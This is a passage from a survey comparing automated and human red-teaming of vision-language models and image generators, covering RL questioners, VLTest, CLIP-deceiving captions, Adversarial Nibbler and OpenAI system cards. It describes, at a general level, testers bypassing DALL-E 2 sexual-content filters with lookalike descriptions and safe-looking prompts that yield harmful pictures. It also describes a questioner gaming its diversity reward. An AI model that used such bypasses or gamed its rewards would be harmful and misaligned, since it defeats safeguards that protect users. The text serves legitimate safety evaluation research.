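This procedure groups questions by the skills they require, whether or not the target answered them correctly, whereas the cluster-then-describe methods look for subsets with many errors. It then calculates the target's failure rate for each skill. For example, the 3-billion-parameter target got 57.5% of the sign recognition questions wrong. An engineer can tell from this that signs are a problem, but not whether small letters, odd angles or the wording of the questions caused the errors. A skill name is therefore vaguer than most of MultiMon's descriptions, and nobody tested the names by giving them to a separate generator.

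### Results on 1,000 photographs

Jain and colleagues drew 1,000 photographs from the COCO collection and compared their questioner with four methods that don't use reinforcement learning. The first only prompts the untrained questioner. The second fine-tunes it on questions from existing benchmarks. The third, expert iteration, has the questioner write questions and fine-tunes it on the ones the target fails, repeating this for five rounds. The fourth, an earlier prompting method called ConMe, uses the target's first response to write a second question. Gemini 3 Flash judged the results.

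In the table, the third column multiplies the first two to give the share of all written questions that were valid and answered wrongly.

| Method | Valid questions | Valid questions answered wrongly | All questions valid and answered wrongly | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained questioner | 83.7% | 32.2% | 27.0% | 109 |
| Fine-tuned on benchmarks | 83.9% | 37.0% | 31.0% | 99 |
| Expert iteration | 88.4% | 38.4% | 33.9% | 103 |
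| ConMe | 76.6% | 39.9% | 30.6% | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.4% | 47.6% | 39.7% | 126 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 86.7% | 50.7% | 44.0% | 109 |

Reinforcement learning ranks first on both measures of failure. The second-best method depends on the measure, because ConMe produced more invalid questions than expert iteration did.

The advantage in the number of skills covered is less certain. The version with the highest failure rate covered 109 skills, the same number as the untrained questioner. The paper's conclusion describes 126 against 109 as 16% more failures, but these numbers count the skills that the questions required, not failures. They also depend on how many questions a method writes, because the count leaves out any skill with 20 or fewer questions. The count was 78 when the questioner wrote one question per photograph, 126 with two and 137 with four.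 Some of that increase would have occurred even if the questioner had only written more questions of the same kinds.

The same cut-off may explain an oddity in the list of skills that only some methods found. Eleven skills, including damage detection and trajectory reasoning, came up only with reinforcement learning, and the target failed about half of the questions on them. Another six, including user interface recognition, came up only with the other methods. Yet a later table gives a 56.6% failure rate on user interfaces for what appears to be the same trained questioner and target. Perhaps the questioner asked about user interfaces too rarely for the skill to count.

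The questions also became more complicated during training. Early ones named an object directly, while later ones described it by texture or position. One asked for the traffic light immediately left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. A wrong answer could come from poor vision, failure to parse a long sentence, or the ambiguity of "south-west" in a photograph.

### A high failure rate can come from one weakness

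The most informative experiment removed parts of the reward. Variety of openings is the entropy of the questions' first two words, so a higher number means a more even mix of openings.

| Reward includes | Valid questions answered wrongly | Variety of openings | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither diversity term | 66.7% | 0.16 | 108 |
| Diversity of meaning only | 56.5% | 0.19 | 118 |
| Both diversity terms | 47.6% | 0.53 | 126 |

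Without the diversity terms, the questioner induced by far the highest failure rate in the target, but it relied on a few templates. Because the target counts badly, the questioner could keep earning rewards by generating "How many" questions about one photograph after another. Each wrong answer was an individual failure, but most added little to what an engineer already knew.

The number of skills fell much less sharply than the variety of openings, from 126 to 108. A count of skills can hide repetition because it ignores how evenly the questions are spread. Suppose one questioner uses ten openings equally often, and another uses "How many" 91% of the time and nine others 1% of the time each. Both use ten openings. The entropy,

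$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

is 2.30 for the first questioner and 0.50 for the second. Since *e*^0.50 is about 1.65, the second questioner's mixture is about as varied as one with fewer than two equally common openings.

The questioner also exploited a weaker version of the wording term, which covered only the first word, by changing that word and keeping the rest of its template. The failure rate was 64.0%, and the variety of openings was again only 0.16.

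A failure rate from such a system is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of variety. It also depends on how much the developers chose to reward the questioner for asking something new. The same target failed 47.6% of valid questions under one reward setting and 66.7% under another. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the target fails when people use it.

### What judging errors do to the comparison

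Gemini agrees with people 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for a judge who guessed, since failure rates are near one half. Many of its individual verdicts must therefore be doubtful. How this affects the comparison between 47.6% and 39.9% depends on which errors Gemini makes.

Let θ be the true failure rate, *s* the share of real failures that the judge detects, and *f* the share of correct answers that it wrongly marks as failures. The measured rate *p* is then

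$$p=s\theta+f(1-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{p-f}{s-f}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, using human-labelled answers to estimate the judge's error rates.

Suppose Gemini correctly judges 75% of real failures and 75% of correct answers, so *s* is 0.75 and *f* is 0.25. The corrected failure rate is then 45.2% for the trained questioner and 29.8% for ConMe. The gap grows from about 8 points to 15 because random errors pull both measured rates towards 50%.

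But the error rates may differ between the two methods. If Gemini wrongly marked 36% of correct answers as failures for the trained questioner's questions, and still 25% for ConMe's, both corrected rates would be about 30% and the advantage would vanish. This is plausible because training rewards any question whose answer the verifier marks as a failure, even by mistake. Long, indirect descriptions could easily cause such mistakes. Gemini was not the verifier in the main training run, which reduces this risk, but it may misjudge answers to the same questions.

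Jain and colleagues report that their human study confirmed the improvement, but the overall agreement of 75% can't establish this because it isn't broken down by method. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators not to assume that a judge makes the same errors on every system, and warns that even a modest bias can reverse the apparent order of two nearly tied systems.

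### Larger targets and stronger questioners

The study tested targets with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A questioner trained by reinforcement learning generated the questions, and the table gives the share of valid questions that each target answered wrongly.

| Questioner | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 47.6% | 44.6% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 51.3% | 54.3% | 39.0% |

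The 8-billion-parameter target did best, but it also belongs to a newer generation, so size alone may not explain the improvement. It failed 12.2% of questions about fine-grained differences, compared with 58.2% for the smallest target. It still failed about half the sign recognition questions.

The larger questioner found more failures in every target and changed which skills looked weak. The 8-billion-parameter target failed 23.5% of the smaller questioner's questions about user interfaces and 50.0% of the larger one's. A low failure rate may therefore mean only that the questioner couldn't write hard enough questions.

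It's unclear how well the method would work on much larger models, where the verifier may be no better at the questions than the target. The main experiment also used models from the Qwen family as the questioner, target and verifier. If the verifier shares a weakness with the target, it accepts the wrong answer, and the questioner gets no reward for finding that weakness. Similarly, MultiMon drops a pair that its reference encoder also confuses.

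### Checking that the right answer has stayed the same

Judging a model's output is easier when the correct answer is already known. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) starts with a dataset question that a model answers correctly, then changes the picture or the wording in ways that should not affect the correct answer. It looks for outputs that change when they shouldn't, which is the opposite of erroneous agreement.

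The program VLTest changes a picture by encoding it as a 32-by-32 grid of entries from a codebook of 8,192 visual patterns, replacing the 15 most common patterns wherever they occur, and turning the grid back into a picture. For the text, one language model paraphrases the sentence and another replaces some of its words. Filters then remove doubtful variants. For example, a new sentence stays only if an inference model finds that it and the original imply each other. This filter raised the share of text variants that kept the right answer from 78.8% to 93.1%.

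If a model's output no longer matches the stored answers, the input becomes a candidate failure. A judge, Llama 4 Maverick, then makes two decisions in separate calls:

1. It compares the new input with the original and decides whether the original answer is still right. It doesn't see the tested model's output at this stage, so that output can't influence the decision.
2. It decides whether the tested model's output is wrong.

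Across six combinations of task and model, the judge confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 candidates as failures. In another 14.8%, the change to the input had altered the right answer, and most of the rest were invalid inputs or correct answers worded differently. Counting every changed output as a failure would have overstated the number of failures by about 22%.

### Testing each change separately

Some failures appear only when VLTest changes both the picture and the text. Before blaming the combination, the program also tests each change alone. In one example, it shifted the shading of some donuts and reworded a question about their colour. The model gave these answers:

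| | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | Brown | Brown |
| Changed picture | Brown | Yellow |

The "original" picture has also been converted to the grid and back. Otherwise, the changed picture would differ from it in small conversion artefacts as well as the intended change.

VLTest counts a joint failure only if the right answer stays the same throughout and the model answers correctly after each change alone but incorrectly after both together. These checks rejected 22.5% of 110,152 joint candidates. Judging the combined input by itself accounted for 19.7 percentage points of that, and the single-change tests added only 2.8.

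The second number is small because VLTest has already used the single-change tests to choose which changes to combine. It runs them first and starts with combinations of changes that the model handled acceptably one at a time, which avoids most of the cases these tests would reject. With random pairing, about 15% of joint tests used at least one change that had already produced an unacceptable output.

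Testing the changes separately isn't enough either. In 8.3% of the joint candidates, each change alone preserved the right answer but making both changed it. For example, suppose the original question asks for the colour of a blue car. If an edit makes only the bonnet green, the car is still mostly blue, so the answer is still "blue". Asking about the front of the original car also gives "blue", but asking about the front of the edited car gives "green".

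Even a confirmed joint failure may not involve a special difficulty with combinations. Where a model provides scores, Duan and colleagues define a margin *m*, which is positive if the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one. If the two effects simply add up, the margin for the combination should be

$$m_{\text{predicted}}=m_{\text{image}}+m_{\text{text}}-m_{\text{original}}.$$

Suppose the original margin is 2.0, the changed picture lowers it to 0.8, and the changed text lowers it to 0.9. The model still answers correctly after either change alone, but the predicted margin for both together is 0.8 + 0.9 − 2.0 = −0.3, which means a wrong answer. Adding the two effects in this way was enough to explain 83.5% of the joint failures with usable scores. In the other 16.5%, the predicted margin was positive, but the model still got the answer wrong.

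### How reliable the judge was

Nine graduate students who weren't authors of the paper labelled samples of the results. They agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the failures reported by VLTest's main version, depending on the task and the type of failure. Each figure for joint failures comes from at most 40 labels, so the uncertainty is considerable. The highest rate, 94.6%, has a 95% confidence interval from 81.8% to 99.3%. If the sample figures are right, roughly 6,300 of the 85,390 confirmed joint failures are mistakes.

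These percentages can't be compared directly with Gemini's 75% because they cover only cases that the judge marked as failures, while the 75% also includes accepted answers. Llama also had the original question and its answer for comparison. This is an advantage of VLTest, but it limits the tests to small variations on questions that already have answers.

The judge also discarded some real failures. The students agreed with 85% to 95% of its rejections in each group they sampled, so requiring every check to succeed gives cleaner results but misses some errors.

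The two commercial models tested, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had between 122 and 194 confirmed joint failures per 1,000 joint tests, although each result comes from only 38 to 45 original questions. As with the trained questioner, the totals count failing inputs, not distinct faults. In the main experiment, VLTest ran 1,000 joint tests on each original input and confirmed an average of about 142 joint failures, so a single picture could account for more than a hundred.

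VLTest doesn't describe what these failures have in common. Two of the researchers sorted 180 of them by hand into five types. The most common were attaching a property to the wrong object (52 cases) and misjudging spatial relations (46). A language model could read the failures and propose descriptions, as in MultiMon, but someone would still have to test those descriptions on new inputs.

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs*, avoid this step by searching over combinations of concepts already described in words, so every result comes with a description. *Discovering Interpretable Failure Modes of Vision Language Models*, another presentation of the work, defines a failure mode as a combination of concepts on which a model consistently fails, such as a nearby pedestrian in certain weather. The number of combinations makes the search difficult.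 Ten concepts with four possible values each give 4¹⁰, or about a million. Someone also has to choose the concepts, and the search would miss a fault that involves none of them.

### Captions written to deceive CLIP

A generator can also attack an encoder directly. Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?*, had the language model Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the captions of photographs so that CLIP would prefer the new caption to the true one. A rewrite counted as a success only if it met four conditions:

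- CLIP gave it a higher similarity to the photograph than the true caption.
- Several inference models agreed that the two captions differed in meaning.
- It changed fewer words than half the average caption length.
- It followed the rules of the task, which could exclude easy tricks such as adding "not".

Before fine-tuning, the language model succeeded for 6.9% of COCO captions with one attempt and 19.2% with four. The team then had it write 64 versions of each training caption and fine-tuned it on the successful ones. This raised its success rate with four attempts to 42.0%, but made its changes to the captions more repetitive, as measured by the entropy of the words it added and removed.

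To fix this, Ahn and colleagues used a program to select, from the successful rewrites, the set of training examples with the most varied changes. The success rate stayed almost the same, at 42.1%, and the entropy rose above its original value. In the work by Jain and colleagues, variety came with a much lower failure rate. One likely reason is that Ahn and colleagues chose only among captions that had already deceived CLIP, so they never had to give up a success for variety.

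Captions selected for deceiving CLIP also met all the conditions for SigLIP, another image-text encoder, 29.4% of the time and for BLIP 19.8% of the time. In contrast, the unreadable texts that Song and colleagues constructed against BERT failed completely on RoBERTa. Fluent captions may transfer better because they exploit weaknesses that several models share.

As with MultiMon's pairs, both captions may fit the photograph even when the second condition is met, in which case CLIP has made no mistake. People who checked 50 rewritten video captions mostly agreed with the inference models, even when they could watch the videos, but the sample was small. The method produces individual failures and measures their variety, but it doesn't name the patterns.

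### A teacher with a running catalogue

*VisionPsy-Nano* combines the two approaches. Besides mining the training pool for the small model's mistakes, its developers had a larger model, the teacher, look for weaknesses that the pool didn't cover. The small model has 460 million parameters and the teacher 27 billion. The teacher keeps a catalogue of weaknesses in words and updates it in rounds:

1. A program samples images, favouring sources on which the small model often fails.
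2. The teacher reads the catalogue and writes up to four questions per image, aimed at known weak spots.
3. The small model answers, and the teacher grades the answers while looking at the image.
4. The teacher rewrites the catalogue using the 40 most recent failures. It can merge, revise or add entries.

The chance of choosing source *s* is proportional to

$$\frac{0.35}{N}+0.65\,r_s,$$

where *N* is the number of sources and *r*<sub>s</sub> is the small model's failure rate on that source so far. With two sources and failure rates of 80% and 20%, the program would take 69.5% of its images from the first and 30.5% from the second. The first term keeps it from abandoning a source after a few good answers.

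The catalogue started with 13 human-written weaknesses, and the teacher added 24, including misreading stem-and-leaf plots and giving gibberish answers to simple sums. The teacher also made the original entries more specific. For instance, it added dropped percent signs and "S$6" read as "56" to an entry about misreading numbers. It is easier to write new failing inputs from such details than from a skill name like "sign recognition".

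The small model failed, fully or partly, on 78.3% of 17,811 graded questions. This rate is even less representative of normal use than the other failure rates, because both the images and the questions targeted known weaknesses.

All 24 new entries appeared by round 51 of 300, and another 10,872 graded questions added none. The developers conclude that the catalogue had become stable. The teacher may have found most of the weaknesses it could find, but the process may instead have stopped producing new entries. The teacher kept writing questions about existing entries, and it had to assign every failure to one of 19 fixed categories, including "other". Running the loop again with an empty starting catalogue or a different teacher would show how much the result depends on each.

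The developers also used the findings to repair the model. Starting from the same checkpoint, the best version trained on targeted data scored 72.5 on document tasks, compared with 70.3 for the best version trained on randomly chosen data. Scores on the other three groups of tasks differed by less than a point. Since the teacher wrote some of the targeted data, part of the improvement may come from its explanations rather than from the choice of weaknesses.

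The developers acknowledge that the loop can't find failures the teacher doesn't recognise. If both models misread a digit on a licence plate in the same way, the teacher marks the answer as correct and adds nothing to the catalogue.

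## Automated discovery compared with human testers before release

A person may immediately notice a mistake that an automatic judge shares with the tested model. Developers therefore also use human red-teaming, usually before release. The testers think like attackers and try to make the system do something it shouldn't.

Red-teamers mostly look for harmful outputs, whereas MultiMon searches for captions that a system confuses. These kinds of failure overlap only partly. For example, a picture with too many books on a shelf is wrong but harmless, while a racist caricature is harmful even if it matches its prompt.

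### How developers organise human red-teaming

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe how OpenAI has worked with outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. A campaign has four steps:

1. OpenAI's staff choose the risks to examine and recruit testers with suitable backgrounds.
2. They decide which version of the system the testers will use.
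3. They provide an interface, instructions and a format for recording results.
4. They sort the results and turn some of them into automated tests.

The choice of testers depends on the product. OpenAI prioritized fields such as natural science and cybersecurity when choosing testers for the language model GPT-4, but gave more weight to experience with misinformation and with bias in pictures for the image generator DALL-E 3.

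Testing an early version without safeguards can reveal what the underlying model is capable of, but the findings may be obsolete by the time the product is ready. Only the released product has all the safeguards that users will encounter, but by then a serious flaw may already have affected someone.

Some testers get open-ended instructions to look for new kinds of risk, while others get a specific threat to test. Testers typically record each prompt and output, the type of problem, its severity and their reasons for that rating. Each record describes a single failure, so someone at the company still has to work out whether it belongs to a pattern and whether any existing policy covers it.

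Ahmad and colleagues give two examples of discoveries that OpenAI made through human testers. Testers of DALL-E 2 got past its defences against sexual images by describing things that merely look similar, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, heard it unintentionally imitate the user's voice, a failure that comparing caption embeddings could not have revealed.

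### What recent system cards report

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* describes the risks and testing of a model that accepts images as input. Outside testing began in March 2024, when ten people tested a version limited to speech and text. In the second phase, 30 people tested a version that also accepted images and had some early safeguards. In the fourth and last phase, testers used the full iPhone app.

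A year later, OpenAI added an image generator to the same model and introduced it in the *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). After internal tests, OpenAI asked outside testers from its own network and from Scale AI to explore a list of topics and try to get around the safeguards. It then converted thousands of their conversations into an automated test that measures whether the system produces something that violates OpenAI's policies and whether it refuses too much. For the video generator Sora 2, OpenAI worked with internal red-teamers, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*.

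The 2026 cards for image generators consist mainly of automated results. In OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, an AI grader judged pictures from 3,112 prompts that OpenAI had designed to produce violations. Based on the consensus of ten judgements per picture, the grader found violations in 685 pictures, of which the safeguards caught 658. The remaining 27, or 0.9% of the total, would have reached a user.

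OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports a similar test of the next generation. The safeguards would have let through an unsafe picture for 1.09% of the prompts with one new model and 1.41% with the other, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. The differences were not statistically significant. The rate for Images 2.0 had been 0.9% in April, so it probably depends a good deal on the choice of prompts.

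Some of the categories are also small. Both new models let through 0% of unsafe pictures in the extremism category, but the published percentages for that category are consistent with a total of 39 prompts. A system with a true failure rate of 7% would still have about a one-in-seventeen chance of passing all 39.

Neither card describes a human red team, though OpenAI may have used one. For Images 2.0, OpenAI had a bioweapons expert examine pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. The expert found a few of them accurate enough that they could help, and OpenAI then applied the precautions it uses for models with high capability in biology.

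### Adversarial Nibbler: a public search for harmful pictures

Developers rarely publish everything that their testers find. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Nibbler*, organised a public competition instead and released the results. They wanted prompts that look safe but produce unsafe pictures, because filters that check the wording easily miss them. The first round ran from July to October 2023:

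1. A participant typed a prompt, and up to 12 pictures appeared in random order. They came from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, but the participant couldn't see which system had made which picture.
2. The participant could keep changing the prompt until a harmful picture appeared, then select it.
3. The participant described the attack, the harm and any group that the picture targeted, and rewrote the prompt to say openly what the picture showed.
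4. Five professional raters, from a pool of 14, judged the prompt and the picture.

A submission earned 0.2 points for each rater who considered the prompt safe and the picture unsafe. To discourage people from repeating one trick, the organisers multiplied each participant's total by a score for variety. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* later built a similar incentive for variety into its questioner's reward.

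Of 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted a total of 1,518 pairs of prompts and pictures. One contributor tried about 7,000 prompts and supplied more than a third of the submissions, while half of the contributors submitted three pairs or fewer. Although the competition was open to everyone, visits to the website suggest that more than half of the participants were in North America and almost none in Africa.

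The table compares the participants' labels with the raters'. One picture can show several types of harm.

| Type of harm | Participants | At least one rater | At least three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |
| Other | 94 | 278 | 38 |

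Participants reported stereotypes or bias in 407 pictures, but a majority of raters agreed in only three cases. Quaye and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in background and experience, and acknowledge that their raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. The competition may also have encouraged participants to submit doubtful cases, since there was no penalty for a rejected picture. A majority vote would have removed almost this entire category from the results.

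In the published figures, about 470 submissions (31%) met the competition's goal, meaning that most raters judged the prompt safe and the picture unsafe. In most of the others, the raters judged both unsafe or saw nothing wrong with the picture. Some raters may have marked a prompt as unsafe because they recognised what the participant was trying to do. Even so, failures reported by people clearly need checking too.

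The form offered a fixed list of attack types, but in 56% of submissions participants chose "other" or reported no particular attack. Quaye and colleagues read the participants' explanations and added two broad types. One was wordplay, including negations that the generators failed to follow. The other exploited gaps in the generators' coverage of religion, culture and history. For instance, some participants showed that the generators represented African and Asian landmarks less well than European and North American ones.

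### AdaVision: people and models searching together

People and programs can also search for failures together. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, a tool that finds photographs for a person to judge. The person starts with a topic, such as "stop sign", and the tool uses CLIP to retrieve matching photographs from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images paired with text. The tested model processes them, and the person marks some of the results as right, wrong or off-topic.

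The next search combines the topic with the photographs that the model got wrong. If *u* is the embedding of the topic and *v* is a mixture of up to three of the photographs' embeddings, the new query is

$$q=\frac{\sin(\lambda\alpha)}{\sin\alpha}\,u+\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\alpha)}{\sin\alpha}\,v,$$

where α is the angle between *u* and *v*, and λ is a random number from 0 to 1. When λ is close to 1, the search mostly follows the words. When it is close to 0, it returns photographs that resemble the earlier failures. If the first failures show snow on the signs, later rounds will probably return more snowy signs, and the person can rename the topic accordingly. The language model GPT-3 also suggests new topics based on those that have produced many failures.

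Forty people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field tried the tool. Sixteen tested an image classifier, 16 an object detector and eight a system that writes captions. Each person had one round with the full tool and another with a plain version that only searched for the topic's words. The two rounds were in random order and on different topics, and each lasted 15 to 20 minutes.

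People found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool as with the plain version. Their task was to find groups of related failures, and 12 of the 40 found at least two such groups with the full tool, compared with one of the 40 with the plain version. They discovered, for example, that Google's object detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow. This is good evidence that suggestions from a program help people search. It doesn't show what a person or a program could do alone, because both versions needed a person to judge the results and a program to fetch the photographs.

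Gao and colleagues compared AdaVision with Domino, an automatic method that groups a classifier's errors and describes each group. Each method produced five descriptions for each of six objects, such as bananas and brooms. The team retrieved 50 new photographs for each description and counted how often two classifiers missed the object.

| Source of the descriptions | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
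|---|---|---|
| Only the object's name | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, first captioning method | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, second captioning method | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The comparison even excludes Domino descriptions that made no sense or left out the object. These made up 62% of the descriptions from the first captioning method and 33% from the second. AdaVision's users had tested only ViT-H/14, but their descriptions also worked better than Domino's on ResNet-50.

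However, the conditions favoured AdaVision. Domino could look for patterns only in ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 photographs per object. ViT-H/14 failed on 11.5% of these, so Domino had only about six errors per object. AdaVision's users could search the five billion images in LAION-5B, and the new test photographs came from the same collection. The team also selected the AdaVision topics with the most failures, and one of the authors ran the sessions for two of the six objects. Part of AdaVision's advantage therefore comes from the larger collection, and an automatic method with access to it might have done much better.

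### Coverage and new discoveries

The best argument for automation is scale. MultiMon compared 190 billion pairs of MS-COCO captions. A person comparing one pair per second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 26,000 years and would soon lose concentration. A program applies the same test to every pair and can repeat the whole search whenever the encoder changes.

But that test detects only the confusion of two captions, while people can notice anything wrong with a single output. In Adversarial Nibbler, a prompt about people eating fried chicken and watermelon produced racist stereotypes of Black people. The picture may well match the prompt exactly, so there is no second caption to compare it with, and someone has to know the history of the stereotype to recognise the harm.

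It is much harder to establish how well each approach finds *new* kinds of failure. No people wrote questions in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, who trained the questioner with reinforcement learning. They write that people overlook subtle details in favour of prominent objects, which may be true, but the experiment did not test it. The nearest substitute for human questioners was a model fine-tuned on questions from existing benchmarks, and its results measure how well a small model imitates those questions. MultiMon's comparison also involved no human testers, and its baseline started with random captions.

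Tong and colleagues report failures beyond those in earlier benchmarks, and Quaye and colleagues found types of attack that their own form had left out. Both projects found systems that ignored negations, so the two approaches evidently find some of the same failures. Neither result shows which approach would find more failures in the same system.

### What each approach costs

Ahmad and colleagues describe outside red-teaming as expensive and warn that smaller organisations may not be able to do it at scale. In Adversarial Nibbler, each rater spent just over five minutes on an example, so five ratings for each of 1,518 submissions took more than 630 hours. At the $14 an hour that NaturalBench annotators earned, the ratings would cost about $8,900, excluding the participants' unpaid time and the organisers' work.

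Automation saves less work than it first appears to, because people still have to check the results. NaturalBench took about 500 hours of annotation even though a program found the candidates. The larger saving comes when a team tests its next model, because it can rerun an automated test with little effort, whereas a human campaign has to start again almost from the beginning.

Testing can also harm the testers, who may have to look at violent or degrading pictures for hours. Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support, and note that the work can be especially hard on people from marginalised groups. Sparing people some of this work is a strong reason to automate, even where a program finds fewer failures.

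### Who can judge whether an output is harmful

Quaye and colleagues also ran automatic safety classifiers on the submitted pictures. The classifiers missed 14% of the pictures that the raters considered unsafe and flagged 13% of those the raters considered safe. They did worse on prompts, with nearly a third of all submissions having a prompt that the classifiers accepted but the raters didn't.

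Classifiers have improved since 2023, but newer ones can still make systematic mistakes. The grader for ChatGPT Images 2.0 used the consensus of ten judgements, which removes some random errors. But if the grader hasn't learned that a gesture is insulting in one country, all ten judgements will probably be wrong in the same way.

Human judgments are also imperfect, as the three confirmed cases of stereotyping show, and their advantage over automatic judges depends on the subject. Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need more and more expertise to judge the output of capable models. Almost anyone can see that a picture is gory, but few people can tell whether the biological procedure in a diagram would work. For such outputs, the realistic alternative to an automatic judge is a small number of specialists.

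### Turning findings into repairs

AdaVision provides the most direct evidence about repair. Gao and colleagues retrained ViT-H/14 on 600 photographs, 20 for each of the 30 failure descriptions from AdaVision, and tested it on other photographs that fit the same descriptions. Its accuracy on these rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, while its accuracy on ImageNet as a whole stayed at 88.4%. Retraining on 600 ordinary photographs of the same objects raised accuracy to 82.5%, so finding the failures accounted for the other 8.7 points, slightly less than half of the gain.

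The repair was easy because each failed photograph already had a correct label, such as "banana". Captioning systems are harder to repair this way, since marking a caption as wrong doesn't provide a correct one. AdaVision also depends on CLIP to retrieve photographs, so CLIP's weaknesses limit what AdaVision's users can find. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval gets worse when a topic involves who does what to whom.

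For DALL-E 3, OpenAI built automated tests from human testers' findings. Testers had found prompts that got past the safeguards, including some for misleading pictures. GPT-4 used these examples to write many more prompts, and a classifier checked whether the language model that prepares requests for DALL-E 3 refused or rewrote them properly. Fixing the safeguards doesn't change the image generator, so it can block a harmful picture but won't correct one that shows a full shelf when the user asked for a few books.

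### Whether publishing failures helps attackers

A description that helps a developer reproduce a failure can also help someone exploit it. MultiMon's descriptions helped people find gaps in a commercial image filter, and Tong and colleagues reported the gaps to the company before publication.

The team thinks releasing such a tool helps defenders more than attackers, partly because companies have access to their users' prompts. It also argues that developers gain more from a systematic search because they have to find every failure, while an attacker needs only one. But a single published example may then be enough for an attacker. The search helps developers only if they repair the failures it finds, and a developer who repairs 13 of 14 still has a vulnerable product.

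Their remaining argument comes from computer security, where experience suggests that attackers eventually find undisclosed flaws. Disclosing flaws early gives developers time to fix them first. This works well for a product on a company's own servers, because the company can update it and withdraw the old version, which is why Tong and colleagues chose such a product for the filter test. It works less well for a model that people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall the copies.

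Ahmad and colleagues are more cautious. They warn that revealing a little-known way around safeguards can speed up misuse, and recommend strictly controlling access to such findings. The two positions are compatible for most of what MultiMon finds. For example, attackers can do little with the fact that an encoder ignores quantifiers, so publishing it carries almost no risk. For failures that defeat a safeguard, the case for publication depends on whether someone can fix the system and has had time to do so. Tong and colleagues support their position with reasoning and precedent, but didn't measure how attackers or developers would use the tool.

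### How to run a fair trial

A fair trial would give automated systems, human testers and mixed teams the same image generator, goal and budget. For example, each team could get $20,000 to cover wages, computing and any checking it wants to do. The cost of developing an automated system should be reported separately, because later searches can reuse the system. Each approach also needs several teams. One participant supplied over a third of Adversarial Nibbler's submissions, so the result of a trial with one human team might depend mostly on who was on it.

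Each team would submit up to 20 failure descriptions. For each one, outside writers who don't know its source would write 50 new prompts based on it and 50 similar prompts that lack the supposed cause. For "ignores quantifiers", the comparison prompts could change a colour instead. Judges would then see only the prompts and pictures, in random order. With failure rates around 50%, the difference between two sets of 50 has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the organisers might confirm a description only if the difference is at least 20 points.

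They would also have to merge duplicates, because otherwise a team could submit "ignores *no*" and "ignores *without*" as two discoveries. One useful test is to retrain the generator on examples of one failure and see whether the other also disappears.

Judges should rate severity on its own scale, and they should include people from the groups that a picture might harm. Reporting how many judges considered an output harmful would preserve the disagreements that a majority vote hides. Severe and minor failures would also be better listed separately than combined in one score. Suppose people find five severe failures and five minor ones, while automation finds one severe failure and 25 minor ones. Automation scores higher, by 28 to 20, if a severe failure counts as much as three minor ones, but people score higher, by 55 to 35, if it counts as much as ten.

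The overlap between the two lists would be informative too. In this example, people found 10 patterns and automation found 26. If 4 appeared on both lists, the two approaches together found 32. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two separate catches, and the same formula gives

$$N\approx\frac{10\times 26}{4}=65$$

patterns in total, which would mean that both approaches missed about 33. The formula assumes that finding a pattern one way makes it neither more nor less likely to turn up the other way. If both approaches tend to find the same obvious failures, the true total is higher. If people mostly find cultural harms and automation mostly finds confused captions, it could be lower.

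Planting faults would give a firmer count. Before the trial, the organisers could train the generator to make ten specific mistakes, some involving confusion between captions and others visible only in a single picture. The share of these that each team found would measure how much it missed, at least for the kinds of mistake the organisers thought to plant.
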